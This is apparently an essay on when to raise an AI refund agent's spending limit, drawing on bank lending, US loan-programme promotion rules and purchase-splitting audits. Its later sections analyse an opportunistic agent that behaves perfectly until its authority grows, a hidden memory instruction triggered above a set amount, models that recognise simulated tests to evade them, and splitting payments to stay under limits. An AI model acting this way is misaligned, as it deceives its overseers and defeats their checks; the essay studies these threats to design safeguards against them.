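At the end of the third year, the bank sees a default rate of 2.6%, less than half the true rate. If it had made 100 loans every year, it would see 4%. An officer who wants a higher limit can therefore improve their record by lending more. Comparing loans of the same age avoids this problem. Berg did this by counting only defaults in the first two years of each mortgage.

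Refunds have shorter delays, but the delays still matter. A courier may take weeks to investigate a missing parcel, and the shop may not open a returned box for days. Suppose it takes 30 days to confirm that a refund was valid. At 900 refunds a day, the agent would have issued 30,000 after about 33 days, but the shop would have final results for only about 3,000 of them. By the rule of three, that supports a $1,000 limit, not a $10,000 one.

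A track record can't show what would have happened if a blocked action had gone ahead. A bank can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so Berg could only estimate how many of the refused mortgages would have defaulted. Engineers who test self-driving cars face the same problem when a safety monitor brakes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the simulation.

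The shop is in a better position than either. A loan has no outcome unless the bank makes it, but whether a lamp arrived broken doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so staff can investigate a random sample of refused claims as well as paid ones. Before staff see a claim above the limit, the shop can have the agent record what it would decide. Otherwise the record won't cover the larger claims on which the agent would need more authority.

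The record should also distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad show that when a log counts failures without recording their type, even a deliberately cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. In the shop, ten wrongly paid $60 claims cost $600, but ten wrongly refused ones could cost $1,800 in lost future orders. A log that only counts errors would show ten in both cases.

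#### Small cases and large ones

The calculation that 30,000 clean cases justify a $10,000 limit assumes that the agent fails as often on large claims as on small ones. Large claims may involve different products, more complicated evidence and more determined fraud. Kaur shows that a clean record on one mix of cases sets no upper bound on the failure rate for another mix, unless there is reason to think the two mixes are alike. In the extreme case, an agent that handled every claim for a $60 lamp correctly could still wrongly approve every $10,000 claim.

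The shop has to check large claims to learn how the refund agent handles them, because its record on small claims may not carry over. Similarly, in the American bank that paid its officers for volume, the damage was worst among loans larger than the bank usually made. A higher limit may also attract people who would not have bothered to deceive the agent for $100. An agent could even behave well on small claims to gain more authority.

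### Who should write the record

A record is also less reliable when the person it judges writes it. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) found that loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina held back bad news until they expected another officer to take over. Each month, an officer rated every borrower's risk from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years.

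Over the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less useful for predicting default. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were as likely to default as firms rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings of the same firms. At the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, the gap was 28 percentage points. Ratings improved in the same way where the officer ended up keeping the borrower, so the prospect of a handover caused the improvement. Ratings that a computer calculated from verifiable information did not show this pattern.

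The officers had good reason to wait. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year lost about 15% of the firms they managed. But if a successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. Officers in the oldest quarter, who probably had less need to prove themselves, didn't change their ratings as the handover approached.

If the bank had used officers' own ratings to raise lending limits at the end of the second year, it would have rewarded people for keeping quiet. Someone other than the officer should therefore write the record, or at least be able to check it, and the officer should know this.

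An AI agent can write a misleading record without any motive to do so. If a doctored photograph convinces the refund agent that a lamp was broken, the agent will probably record the claim as valid. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) warns that test results, error rates and histories often come from the same session that would gain authority from them. It suggests relying on evidence the agent can't produce itself, such as an independent evaluation.

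In the shop, the payment system can record the amounts, and the warehouse and the courier can report what they found. Staff who don't run the agent can then check a random sample of cases. They should choose the sample themselves, because the agent might otherwise supply only the cases it handled with confidence.

A second AI model could check more cases at lower cost, but it may share the agent's mistakes. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The effect was strongest for some models from the grader's own company. Adding more models may help little, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones. The shop can have staff recheck some of the cases the second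 model approved to measure how often it misses the agent's mistakes.

### When the AI agent changes

The refund agent's record is harder to attribute than a loan officer's, because the shop or its vendor can replace the agent's model, rewrite its instructions, add tools or clear its memory.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) locates an agent's identity in its memory, its code and the record of who it is, so the agent remains the same when someone moves it to another server or gives it a new model. That makes sense for a user who wants an assistant to remember an unfinished task. But the paper acknowledges that the model shapes current behaviour and capability, which are what a track record measures. The refund agent can therefore lose its limit after a model change, even if it keeps its name and notes.

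Zhang and Zhang instead assign authority to the model together with everything around it, including its instructions, memory and tools. They list six kinds of change that can make an earlier grant out of date. The table applies them to the shop.

| What changes | Example | What happens to the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The developer replaces the model | The shop tests the agent again and starts a new record unless the change is clearly minor |
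| Tools | The agent gains access to discount codes | It still counts for refunds, but the record for codes starts at zero |
| Delegation | The agent asks another AI agent to assess photographs | The second agent needs its own record |
| Task | The agent goes from drafting decisions to paying refunds | The drafts are useful but weaker evidence |
| Trusted sources | The agent saves a customer's claim as a lasting rule | Staff remove the rule and recheck the cases it affected |
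| Enforcement | The payment system stops checking for duplicate refunds | The shop suspends the limit until the check works |

Zhang and Zhang propose stating beforehand which changes to an agent leave its grant of authority in force. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent is only asking to make a small payment. Resetting the record after every change would be simple, but an agent would then lose its record over something as harmless as a corrected spelling mistake. Checking only the list of tools would miss a new model or a poisoned memory.

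Memory is the hardest part to handle this way because it may change with every conversation. The shop could let the agent keep temporary notes while it works on a claim, and have staff approve any lasting additions to its memory once a month. Each approved batch would count as an update, with a date and a test.

Evidence can also remain valid but no longer apply, a distinction Shajari makes. The old version did handle 3,000 claims correctly, but that record may be weak evidence about the new one. If the shop returns to the old version, the evidence may apply again, but the old version's authority need not return. Under the scheme in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), going back to an earlier version doesn't revive its expired authority, and an agent that splits in two must divide its authority instead of copying it.

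#### Giving partial credit for the old record

Resetting an agent's track record to zero wastes evidence if the new version or setting is probably no worse than the old. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the habit of either keeping or discarding all the old evidence. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer, when dangerous conditions are less common.

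The calculation assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter for the car, and 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving situations. It then finds the lowest confidence consistent with these assumptions and the evidence. In the example, 1,000 situations without a failure in winter provide as much evidence as about 120 in summer.

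That exchange rate doesn't hold in general, because the value of the old record levels off as it grows. Even an endless winter record can't remove the doubt about whether summer is different. The calculation also assumes that the car's software stays the same, with updates left to future work. If the shop put a new model in its refund agent, it would need separate evidence that the new model is no worse, such as a test of both versions on the same past claims.

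Even a small doubt about an update can outweigh a long record. Strigini (2025) gives the example of newly certified airliners. If 90% of new models have an accident risk of at most one in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have a risk of one in 100, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10%.

Suppose the shop is 90% sure that an update leaves the refund agent's failure rate at 0.01%, but sees a 10% chance that it raises the rate to 5%. The expected failure rate is then about 0.5%, or 50 times the old rate. A short trial removes most of this risk, because an agent with a 5% failure rate has less than a 1% chance of completing 100 cases without a failure. After 100 clean cases, the expected rate falls to about 0.013%. A subtler fault is harder to catch. An agent that fails in 0.5% of cases would pass the same trial 61% of the time.

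### The case for gradual extension

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) makes the strongest case for extending operation step by step. Its main example is self-driving vehicles, where proving a very low accident rate in advance could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The paper instead considers the chance of no mishap over the next limited period. If that chance is high enough, the vehicles can operate for that period and collect the evidence for the next one.

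The method starts from the prior confidence, *P*, that the system has no fault capable of causing a mishap. A system with such a fault will eventually cause a mishap. Each period without a mishap makes it more likely that the system has no such fault, because some faulty systems would already have failed.

Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system gets through the past period without a mishap, and let the future period be *k* times as long. The chance of no mishap in the future period is then

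[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. If the prior confidence is 92% and the future period is five times as long as the past one, that value is about 0.69 and the answer is 95%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 refund agents, 80 have a fault and 920 don't. About 55 of the faulty agents get through 3,000 refunds without a failure, so about 975 agents have clean records. Only about nine of those 55 would also get through the next 15,000 refunds without a failure. Adding the 920 agents with no fault, about 929 of the 975, or 95%, would do so.

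The prior confidence matters a great deal. This table shows how much is necessary for 95% confidence in no further mishap.

| Future period, compared with the past | Further refunds after 3,000 clean ones | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 times | 120 | 7% |
| 0.2 times | 600 | 50% |
| 1 time | 3,000 | 82% |
| 5 times | 15,000 | 92% |
| 100 times | 300,000 | 95% |

Someone who starts with little confidence can safely extend operation only a little. For a very long extension, nearly all the confidence has to come from before the record began. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this, saying their method doesn't create evidence out of nothing.

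A growing fleet also uses up the permitted operation sooner. In this example, one clean year supports five more years if the number of vehicles stays the same, but only about another year and a half if the number grows at a steady rate from the start.

The method relies on assumptions that a refund agent may not meet. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that a simple safety device has no faults, but generally not that complex software dependent on machine learning has none. Nobody could reasonably be 92% sure that a refund agent will never misjudge a claim. The shop might be that sure that the fixed rules in its payment system will never pay the same order twice. The clean record would then justify relying on those rules for longer, but not on the agent's judgement.

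The system and the way people use it must also stay the same, unless there is good evidence that changes are harmless. Future cases must resemble past ones. If the refund agent met every other condition, 3,000 clean refunds would support 15,000 more refunds of up to $100, but not 100 refunds of $1,000, because a higher limit brings in different cases. A small increase, say from $100 to $120, is easier to defend because the new claims are probably similar to the old ones, but the shop still has to check that they are.

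Finally, the method assumes that no mishap has occurred, and a single one destroys the confidence built up so far. Losing that confidence is reasonable when a car crashes in its first weeks. But a refund agent that handles 900 claims a day will soon make an ordinary mistake, and the shop can learn more by counting mistakes than by hoping for none. If staff find 30 in a random sample of 3,000 unrelated refunds, the agent's failure rate is probably between about 0.7% and 1.4%. This estimate doesn't require the shop to assume that the agent could be faultless.

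## Rules for raising a limit

Suppose the shop has found that its refund agent makes mistakes in about 1% of cases. To decide whether to raise the agent's limit, the shop needs a promotion rule that sets how good the record must be, how long it must last and who has to agree. The proposal's fifth premise is that this rule will not promote an agent that behaves well only until its limit goes up.

US government lending programmes publish their promotion rules, so these are easier to study than a bank's internal rules. The programmes delegate to whole lenders instead of individual loan officers, but the problem of deciding when to raise a limit is the same.

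### Promotion rules in US lending programmes

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures mortgages, so it bears much of the loss when a borrower defaults. The FHA delegates authority when it lets a private lender decide which mortgages qualify for insurance.

*Eligibility Requirements and Underwriting Procedures*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, as of August 2026, requires a lender to submit 15 mortgages it has processed itself before it can approve mortgages without prior review by HUD. If HUD finds the work satisfactory, it may grant this authority. Otherwise, it can refuse or keep reviewing the lender's cases. The lender also needs five years of experience with home mortgages, or a senior officer who has managed such lending for five years.

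Fifteen clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 18%, so the test mainly catches lenders that haven't understood the requirements. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2016-21* (2016) describes the test's purpose as evaluating a lender's qualifications, experience and expertise. The letter also shifted risk to lenders. Those that entered the test phase from April 2017 onwards must submit each mortgage after lending the money, and HUD won't insure it until they have corrected any faults. The shop could similarly have its vendor repay every invalid refund during the trial.

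A lender could try to pass with easy cases, so HUD's *Pre-Closing Test Cases*, an archived guide, allowed no more than five of the 15 to be simplified refinancings or loans that an automated system had assessed. The shop could also require a minimum number of difficult claims, such as ones where the customer's account conflicts with the delivery scan. It should also check how many claims the agent refers, because an agent that refers every difficult claim will build a clean record on the easy ones.

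Passing the test for one kind of loan doesn't give a lender authority over another. Reverse mortgages, which let older homeowners borrow against their homes without monthly repayments, require a separate test of five cases. A lender that wants to approve condominium projects must complete five reviews to HUD's satisfaction, and until then it sends HUD every recommendation before acting on it.

Checks can stay as frequent, or become more frequent, right after a promotion. Under an earlier HUD handbook, since superseded, the agency reviewed the first 30 cases a lender submitted after full approval, twice as many as in the test for approval. Those cases were especially informative because they were the first in which the lender could act without asking.

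#### A record compared with other lenders

Lenders with full approval can apply to insure mortgages themselves if they promise to cover certain losses. The eCFR requires that, for two years, the lender's rate of claims and defaults was no more than 150% of the average in the states where it operates. If that average is 4%, the lender's rate can be up to 6%.

A relative standard is fairer than a fixed one when conditions change. In a recession the average might rise to 8%, and a lender with a rate of 10% would still qualify. But the standard also loosens if all lenders become careless at the same time. The shop could compare the refund agent with staff who decide similar claims, as long as it also sets an absolute maximum. Comparing the agent with copies of itself would be useless, since they share its mistakes.

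Giving an AI agent a new model raises much the same question as a merger of lenders, for which the FHA has a rule. A company formed by a merger can qualify with less than two years of its own history. At least one of the merged lenders must already have had the authority, every lender that had it must have met the standard for two years, and their combined record must meet it too. The company gets credit for past performance, but one lender's good record can't hide another's bad one. The rule works because the merged company keeps the old loans, whereas a new model may share nothing with the model that produced the agent's record.

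#### Authority that has to be renewed

The Small Business Administration (SBA) guarantees part of the money that banks lend to small businesses. For general-purpose loans of up to $350,000, it guarantees 85% of a loan of up to $150,000 and 75% of a larger one. If a borrower defaults on $200,000 and the bank recovers nothing, the SBA loses $150,000 and the bank loses $50,000. The bank has a reason to lend carefully because it shares the loss, whereas a refund agent has no money at stake.

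Under the Preferred Lenders Program, a bank can approve such loans without asking the SBA first. The regulations in eCFR don't require a set number of test loans. Officials weigh the lender's ability, past performance, compliance with the rules and other risks, including rapid growth. Considering growth is sensible because it can make a default rate look lower than it is. The authority lasts at most two years before renewal, or one year if the lender has made SBA loans for less than three years.

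A preferred lender generally can't use this authority to reduce its own exposure to a borrower. Otherwise, a bank worried about an old loan could replace it with a guaranteed one and pass most of the risk to the government. A strong record isn't a good reason to let someone decide cases in which they have a stake.

Authority can also remove the right to ask for help. From June 2025, these lenders could send a loan to the SBA for a decision only if it refinanced the lender's own debt or was a certain kind of international trade loan, according to *Release of SOP 50 10 8* (2025), a notice from their trade association, NAGGL. The SBA's *Lender and Development Company Loan Programs* lists a newer edition of the agency's lending manual, effective 1 October 2026.

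The Department of Agriculture, which guarantees 90% of some rural home loans, expects to let its delegated lenders refer a loan in some circumstances. The refund agent needs that option too. Even if a higher limit permits it to decide a $400 claim, it should be able to refer the claim when it can't assess it.

USDA's *Single Family Housing Guaranteed Loan Program* (2026) sets out rules that the department plans to implement on 28 September 2028. A lender will need two years in the programme, two years of meeting standards for late payments, defaults and losses, and yearly training. The department will admit lenders gradually over at least three years to study the first results. One respondent objected that early entrants would have an advantage over their competitors. Copies of one AI agent don't compete with each other, so this objection doesn't apply to them. The shop could raise the limit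 for a tenth of the larger claims, leave the rest with staff and compare the results.

| Authority | Evidence required | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| FHA: approve mortgages | 15 satisfactory test cases | Until HUD ends it |
| FHA: approve reverse mortgages | 5 satisfactory test cases | Until HUD ends it |
| FHA: approve condominium projects | 5 satisfactory reviews | Until HUD ends it |
| FHA: insure mortgages directly | Two years at or below 150% of the state average for claims and defaults | While the rate stays there |
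| SBA: approve small-business loans | No fixed number; officials judge ability, performance and risk | Up to two years, or one for newer lenders |
| Rural home loans, from 2028 | Two years of meeting performance standards | Review at least every two years |

These rules show what agencies consider reasonable, but they don't show what works best. A lender that fails the test doesn't get the authority, so nobody can observe how the lender would have used it.

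### Rules proposed for AI agents

*The Digital Apprentice*, by two employees of the company Pheo, applies its promotion rule to each skill separately. An agent first only observes, then drafts work that a person reviews in full, then proposes actions that a person approves, and finally acts alone while people handle exceptions. In the shop, refunding damaged goods and refunding missing parcels could be separate skills at different stages.

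A person alone decides when the agent may start drafting. Each later promotion depends on the agent's record over windows, which are blocks of consecutive cases. The correction rate, written ρ, is the share of cases in a window that a person had to correct. The agent moves up only if it meets all four conditions in the table. The shop's figures are invented and assume windows of 100 refunds.

| Condition | Meaning | Example |
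|---|---|---|
| ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago) | The correction rate has fallen | Staff corrected 12 refunds then and 4 now |
| ρ(now) ≤ a threshold | Few corrections remain | 4% is below a threshold of 5% |
| Enough cases reach a minimum quality score | The work is good by a separate measure | 97 refunds reach the minimum score, and the shop requires 95 |
| A person has authorised the promotion | The record alone is not enough | The manager signs |

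The third condition applies only if the organisation has a scoring method that it has validated.

The first condition, a falling correction rate, excludes an agent that needs no corrections from the start but can admit one that starts badly and improves. A strategic agent, or a vendor preparing one for a trial, would therefore benefit from making some early mistakes. The condition is also easy to meet by luck. If the agent's true error rate stays at 4%, it still has about a 43% chance of needing fewer corrections in one window of 100 than in the previous one. The shop would do better to require a low rate in several successive windows, whether or not it is falling.

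*The Digital Apprentice* also warns that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. The correction rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose the agent makes 12 mistakes in every 100 refunds and never improves. If the reviewer catches all of them in the first window but only a third in the fourth, the correction rate falls from 12% to 4%, and the agent meets the first two conditions.

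To guard against this, the paper recommends occasionally planting mistakes for reviewers to find, much as the shop could mix invented claims in with its referrals. If a reviewer finds eight of 20 planted mistakes, they are catching about 40%. If they also correct four real mistakes, that would suggest there were about ten in total. The estimate is rough, since planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

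The paper's pilot was too small to test any of this. It used 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison, one collection of professional material, and one AI model to judge another's answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the agent had material describing the professional's methods. When the requests moved to a new topic, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it. The paper reports no significance tests and no promotion decision, so it can't show that agents promoted under the rule perform well afterward.

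#### Scores and job grades

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design built from the company's own products. Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, where it can only read and list information. Its score out of 100 is based on its last 50 actions and weights accuracy at 25%, safety, consistency and compliance at 20% each, and efficiency at 15%. To enter the second, third or fourth tier, the agent has to hold a score of at least 46, 76 or 96 for the whole 50-action window. Each threshold is five points above the level at which the agent would drop back, so that small changes in its score don't repeatedly move it between tiers.

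AWS sets a minimum safety score because an average can hide a serious weakness. Without it, an agent that scored zero on safety and full marks on everything else would have a total of 80, enough for the third tier. The safety score also can't exceed the percentage of proposed actions that operators accept, so if they reject 30%, it can be at most 70.

The 50-action window seems short. Even if all 50 actions went well, the agent could still fail in about 6% of cases. At 900 claims a day, the refund agent would complete 50 in about 80 minutes. AWS doesn't describe any human approval for a promotion or report how agents behaved after moving up. In the top tier, the agent has full access and people check only afterwards.

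*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, treats raising an agent's limit more like promoting an employee. Its four levels are intern, junior, senior and principal. To move up, an agent has to pass checks on its performance, security, value to the business and record of incidents, and then the people responsible have to approve the promotion. The check on business value is unusual. With it, the shop wouldn't raise an agent's limit if there were too few large claims to justify the extra risk, even if the agent had earned the increase.

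#### How people extend autonomy in practice

Many people give AI agents more freedom without any written rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be a reasonable response to approval fatigue, but it works only for actions a person can stop or undo in time. The data can't show that the agent had earned the extra freedom, because people who had bad experiences may have stopped using it, leaving a more trusting group.

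### The patience objection

All these rules assume that good conduct at one level is evidence about conduct at the next. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains why it may not be. In the model, a person repeatedly relies on an adviser who may be a friend with the same aims or an enemy with opposite ones. An enemy often tells the truth while little is at stake, because a reputation for honesty makes a later lie more damaging. Once the enemy has lied, the person stops believing the adviser.

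The same reasoning applies to a rising limit. Suppose an agent is either reliable, and always acts properly, or an opportunist that will misuse its authority once and then lose it. The limit starts at *L* and grows by a factor *g* at each step. The opportunist discounts the future by a factor *d*, so a dollar one step from now is worth *d* dollars today. Misusing the limit now is worth *L*. Waiting one step makes it worth *gdL*, so the opportunist gains by waiting whenever

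*gd* > 1

If the limit grows tenfold at each step and *d* is 0.9, then *gd* is 9.

| Steps waited | Limit | Value to the opportunist today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $8,100 |
| 3 | $100,000 | $72,900 |

The opportunist behaves perfectly until it reaches the top. A clean record up to that point can't distinguish it from the reliable agent, because both would produce the same one. If *q* is the initial probability that the agent is an opportunist, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean record:

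(*q* × 1) / [*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 1] = *q*

The two ones are the chances that an opportunist and a reliable agent would each have a clean record. They are equal, so a shop that starts with a 5% suspicion that its agent is an opportunist should still put the chance at 5% after 30,000 clean refunds. By then, the expected loss from one misused payment has risen from $5 at the first limit to $5,000 at the last.

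Bishop and colleagues' case for extending authority gradually depends on some faulty systems failing early, but an opportunistic system does not fail early. This problem is separate from having too small a sample.

The FHA's test is partly protected because its test mortgages are the same kind the lender will approve later. Promotion removes the prior review but doesn't multiply the size of each loan. The number of loans can still grow, so a dishonest lender could process 15 mortgages honestly and then approve hundreds of bad ones.

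An AI agent can behave like the opportunist without having a plan. Training may have given it a tendency that appears only when large sums are involved. Someone could also have planted an instruction in its memory that takes effect above a certain amount. Or a customer may be the one with a plan, making several honest $60 claims before a false one for $1,000.

### Making patience less rewarding

The most direct answer is to raise the limit more slowly. If *d* is 0.9, an opportunist stops gaining from waiting once *g* is below about 1.11. If the shop raises the limit by 10% at each step, waiting turns $100 into $110, which is worth only $99 to the opportunist today. It therefore misuses the $100 limit immediately, and the shop loses $100 but learns that the agent is an opportunist.

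Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) studies partnerships in which the stakes rise over time and each person knows whether they want to cooperate or exploit the other, but not what the other wants. If the stakes start low enough and rise gradually enough, people who want to cooperate can build a partnership even when they are pessimistic about each other, because those who intend to betray do so early, when they can do little harm.

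Limits raised this way grow slowly. At 10% a step, a limit takes 49 steps to get from $100 to $10,000, or about four years of monthly increases. The shop also has to know *d*. If the opportunist is more patient and *d* is 0.99, the limit can grow by only about 1% a step, and the same increase takes roughly 38 years. Shorter steps don't help, because a week's wait deters the opportunist less than a month's, so each increase has to be smaller.

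The value of *d* also depends on how likely the agent is to remain in use. If the shop replaces its model often, an opportunist has less reason to wait for a limit it may never get. But each replacement restarts the record, and a new version from the same developer might share the old one's tendencies.

#### Checks that look like ordinary work

A second answer is to test the agent on high-stakes tasks before giving it any real authority over them. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a delegator who can neither restrict a possibly misaligned AI system's options nor punish it, but can make it forget. The delegator simulates the task many times. Because the system can't remember earlier runs or tell a simulation from the real task, it has to behave the same way in both. Tests can then expose a misaligned system, and the possibility of a test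 can restrain one that is already in use.

Suppose the refund agent sees ten claims for $10,000 each in random order, nine of them simulated. An opportunist that misuses the first large claim it sees has a 90% chance of choosing a simulated one. If it does, the shop withdraws the agent and loses nothing. The simulated claims therefore reduce the expected loss from $10,000 to $1,000.

An AI agent is easier to test this way than a loan officer. The shop can erase the agent's memory and show it the same case 50 times, which a bank can't do with an officer. The shop's payment system can also intercept the money without the agent noticing. AWS's design similarly places artificial cases with known correct behaviour in a small share of live work and checks which tools the agent uses and in what order.

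The method works less well the better an agent can tell simulated claims from real ones, and some AI models recognise tests. Suppose the opportunist recognises each simulated claim 80% of the time, never mistakes the real one for a test, and misuses the first claim that seems real. Its chance of reaching the real claim uncaught rises from 10% to about 45%. If it recognised every simulated claim, the nine tests would never catch it.

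Invented claims often have telltale features, such as a customer with no history or an order number in the wrong format. The shop could reduce these by replaying real claims from previous years with the original photographs, messages and delivery records. It should also run the tests at normal hours and through its usual tools, since an agent might notice a difference in either.

#### Evidence beyond conduct

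If two kinds of agent behave identically, the shop needs evidence other than their behavior to tell them apart. It could ask the vendor how each model was trained and what the training rewarded. Researchers also examine models' internal computations, which may differ even when two models give the same answers.

Even an imperfect check of this kind can provide more evidence than a long clean record. For example, a check might raise an alarm for 60% of opportunists and 5% of reliable agents. If the shop starts with a 5% suspicion that an agent is an opportunist and the agent passes, the suspicion falls to about 2.2%. In the tenfold example, no number of clean refunds could have lowered it that far. These error rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would require a collection of models with known tendencies.

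Lending programmes also use evidence that doesn't depend on how a lender behaves when it knows it is being checked. The FHA, for example, requires five years of experience and a registered underwriter, as well as 15 cases that the lender knows HUD will inspect.

### Authority in a long relationship

A ladder is based on the idea that good conduct should lead to steadily growing authority. Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos reach a different conclusion in *Repeated Delegation* (2020). In their model, a series of projects arrives, and only the decision-maker can see which are good. The decision-maker wants to carry out every project, while the delegator, who pays for them, wants only the good ones. The two can't use bonuses or make binding promises.

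The delegator can still reward restraint by allowing more freedom later. The best arrangements work like a budget, in which a decision-maker who turns down a bad project today keeps more room to approve future projects, including some bad ones. But the delegator has to accept the harm that freedom causes and can't commit to allowing it without limit. Over time, the arrangement becomes more cautious, leaving the decision-maker less freedom to approve doubtful projects.

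This result depends on the model's assumption that both sides know from the start that their aims differ, so it applies to managing a known bias, not discovering a hidden one. Still, it is a reason not to treat a higher limit as something the delegator owes for past service. A bank may need to raise a good loan officer's limit to keep them, but the shop owes its refund agent no increase and can leave the limit unchanged after any number of good months.

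The budget itself could be useful even if the agent doesn't care about having more freedom. The shop might give the agent $1,000 a month for goodwill credits and let it carry over part of what it doesn't spend. The agent could then be generous in an unusual case without having permission to be generous in every case.

### A fixed top limit

The last answer to the patience objection is to set a maximum limit in advance. This caps what opportunistic agents can gain by waiting, though it doesn't reveal which agents are opportunists. It also doesn't require knowing how patient they are or how well they recognise tests.

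The shop can choose the top limit by comparing the cost of review with the possible loss at each step. Suppose it raises the limit from $100 to $1,000 and doubles the daily total to $90,000 to make room for the larger claims. If 99 of the 100 claims above $100 it receives each day are for $1,000 or less, staff no longer have to review those 99, which saves about $250 a day. If there is a 5% chance that the agent is an opportunist that would take the extra $45,000 in a single day, the expected loss rises by $2,250, which the savings cover in about nine days.

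Raising the limit again, to $10,000, might require a daily total of $500,000. This would add $20,500 in expected loss and save the shop one five-minute review a day, worth $2.50. The savings would take more than 22 years to cover the added loss, so the limit should stay at $1,000 however good the agent's record becomes.

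## Splitting and other ways of staying below a limit

A refund agent with a $100 limit can pay a customer $480 by issuing five refunds of $96. If the payment system checks each refund separately, it approves all five, and no employee sees the claim. The shop's daily cap of $45,000 doesn't stop the refunds, because $480 is only about 1% of it.

The proposal's sixth premise is that nobody can stay below the limit by splitting a large action into several small ones. If splitting is possible, the premise is false, and the real limit is $100 multiplied by the number of payments the agent can make. A limit of $100 per order is safer than $100 per payment, but only if the payment system adds up all the refunds on an order. Even then, a customer with five orders could collect $480 in refunds.

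### Purchases cut into small payments

Government auditors often find splitting on the payment cards that staff use for small purchases. In Anchorage, Alaska, the Office of Internal Audit's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) identified at least 18 purchases that city employees had split into 51 payments totaling $129,328. One cardholder with a $2,500 limit paid a $4,165 invoice in two equal parts. In another case, four people in the same department made 13 payments over 11 days to buy drones and accessories for $37,814.

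The cardholders told the auditors they thought this was allowed because they had made the payments on different days or wanted the items for different purposes. But the city's guide prohibits spreading a purchase over several days, sellers or cards to stay within the limit, and similar items generally count as one purchase. Tables, chairs and filing cabinets, for example, all count as furniture. Some cardholders may have been making excuses, but others may have split purchases without realising it.

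The audit doesn't show how common splitting was, because the auditors chose payments by judgement, not at random, from the year's 40,834. The city's managers replied that they would monitor purchases above $5,000 for signs of splitting, which would miss the $4,165 invoice.

Some cases of splitting are much more obvious. FEDweek, a news service for US federal employees, describes an audit of purchase cards at the Department of Veterans Affairs. One cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and, 22 minutes later, bought 16 more from the same seller at the same price. Another split an order for three copier rentals into three payments within four minutes. The auditors blamed approving officials for not monitoring cardholders adequately.

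### Loans in other people's names

A loan officer can split a loan to avoid committee review. Suppose the officer can approve up to $150,000 and anything above $500,000 goes to the committee. The officer could split a $540,000 loan to a builder into four loans of $135,000 to four companies the builder owns. The officer can approve all four, but if the building project fails, all four loans will probably default.

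Nominee loans are harder to detect because the person named as the borrower passes the money to someone else, so the bank's records show several unconnected borrowers. Insiders use them to get around both legal limits and the bank's own.

Reg Report's *Texas bank's failure continues to echo with report placing some blame* (2020) describes a bank president who made false loans in the names of several people, including real customers. According to federal prosecutors, the president spent the money on friends' businesses and personal expenses, and the bank lost about $11 million. The president also admitted setting fire to files in the boardroom the day before state regulators were due to review the bank.

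*Suspicious Activity Report Initiates Bank Failure Investigation*, a case summary from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, describes a loan officer who used nominee loans to buy a second bank, then made nominee loans there to repay the first ones. Judged only by repayment, the first loans would have looked good. This is another reason to check where the money went before counting a repaid loan towards an officer's track record.

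A customer can exploit the refund agent in a similar way by opening five accounts and claiming $96 through each. The agent may handle every claim honestly and still pay one person $480.

### Values just below a threshold

In July 2006 the Czech Republic let public bodies avoid open auctions for smaller contracts. If officials expected a construction project to cost less than 20 million koruna (about $1 million), they could choose at least five firms and ask only those to bid. Palguta and Pertold (2017) found that contracts then clustered just below the new thresholds, a pattern economists call bunching.

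Palguta (2016), a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study, estimates that there were 1,364 more contracts just below the thresholds than there would otherwise have been, or about 11% of all contracts public bodies awarded under the simpler procedure. Of the extra contracts, 581 were for construction, 501 for services and 282 for goods. Goods may show less bunching because their prices are easier to compare.

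Officials could get below a threshold without splitting a project, because they estimated its value themselves. They used standard costs that nobody enforced, and the final price could be higher than the estimate. Some may have trimmed a project to avoid a slow auction. But the manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners, which suggests that some officials had worse reasons. The study has no data on the quality of the work, so it can't measure the full harm to the public.

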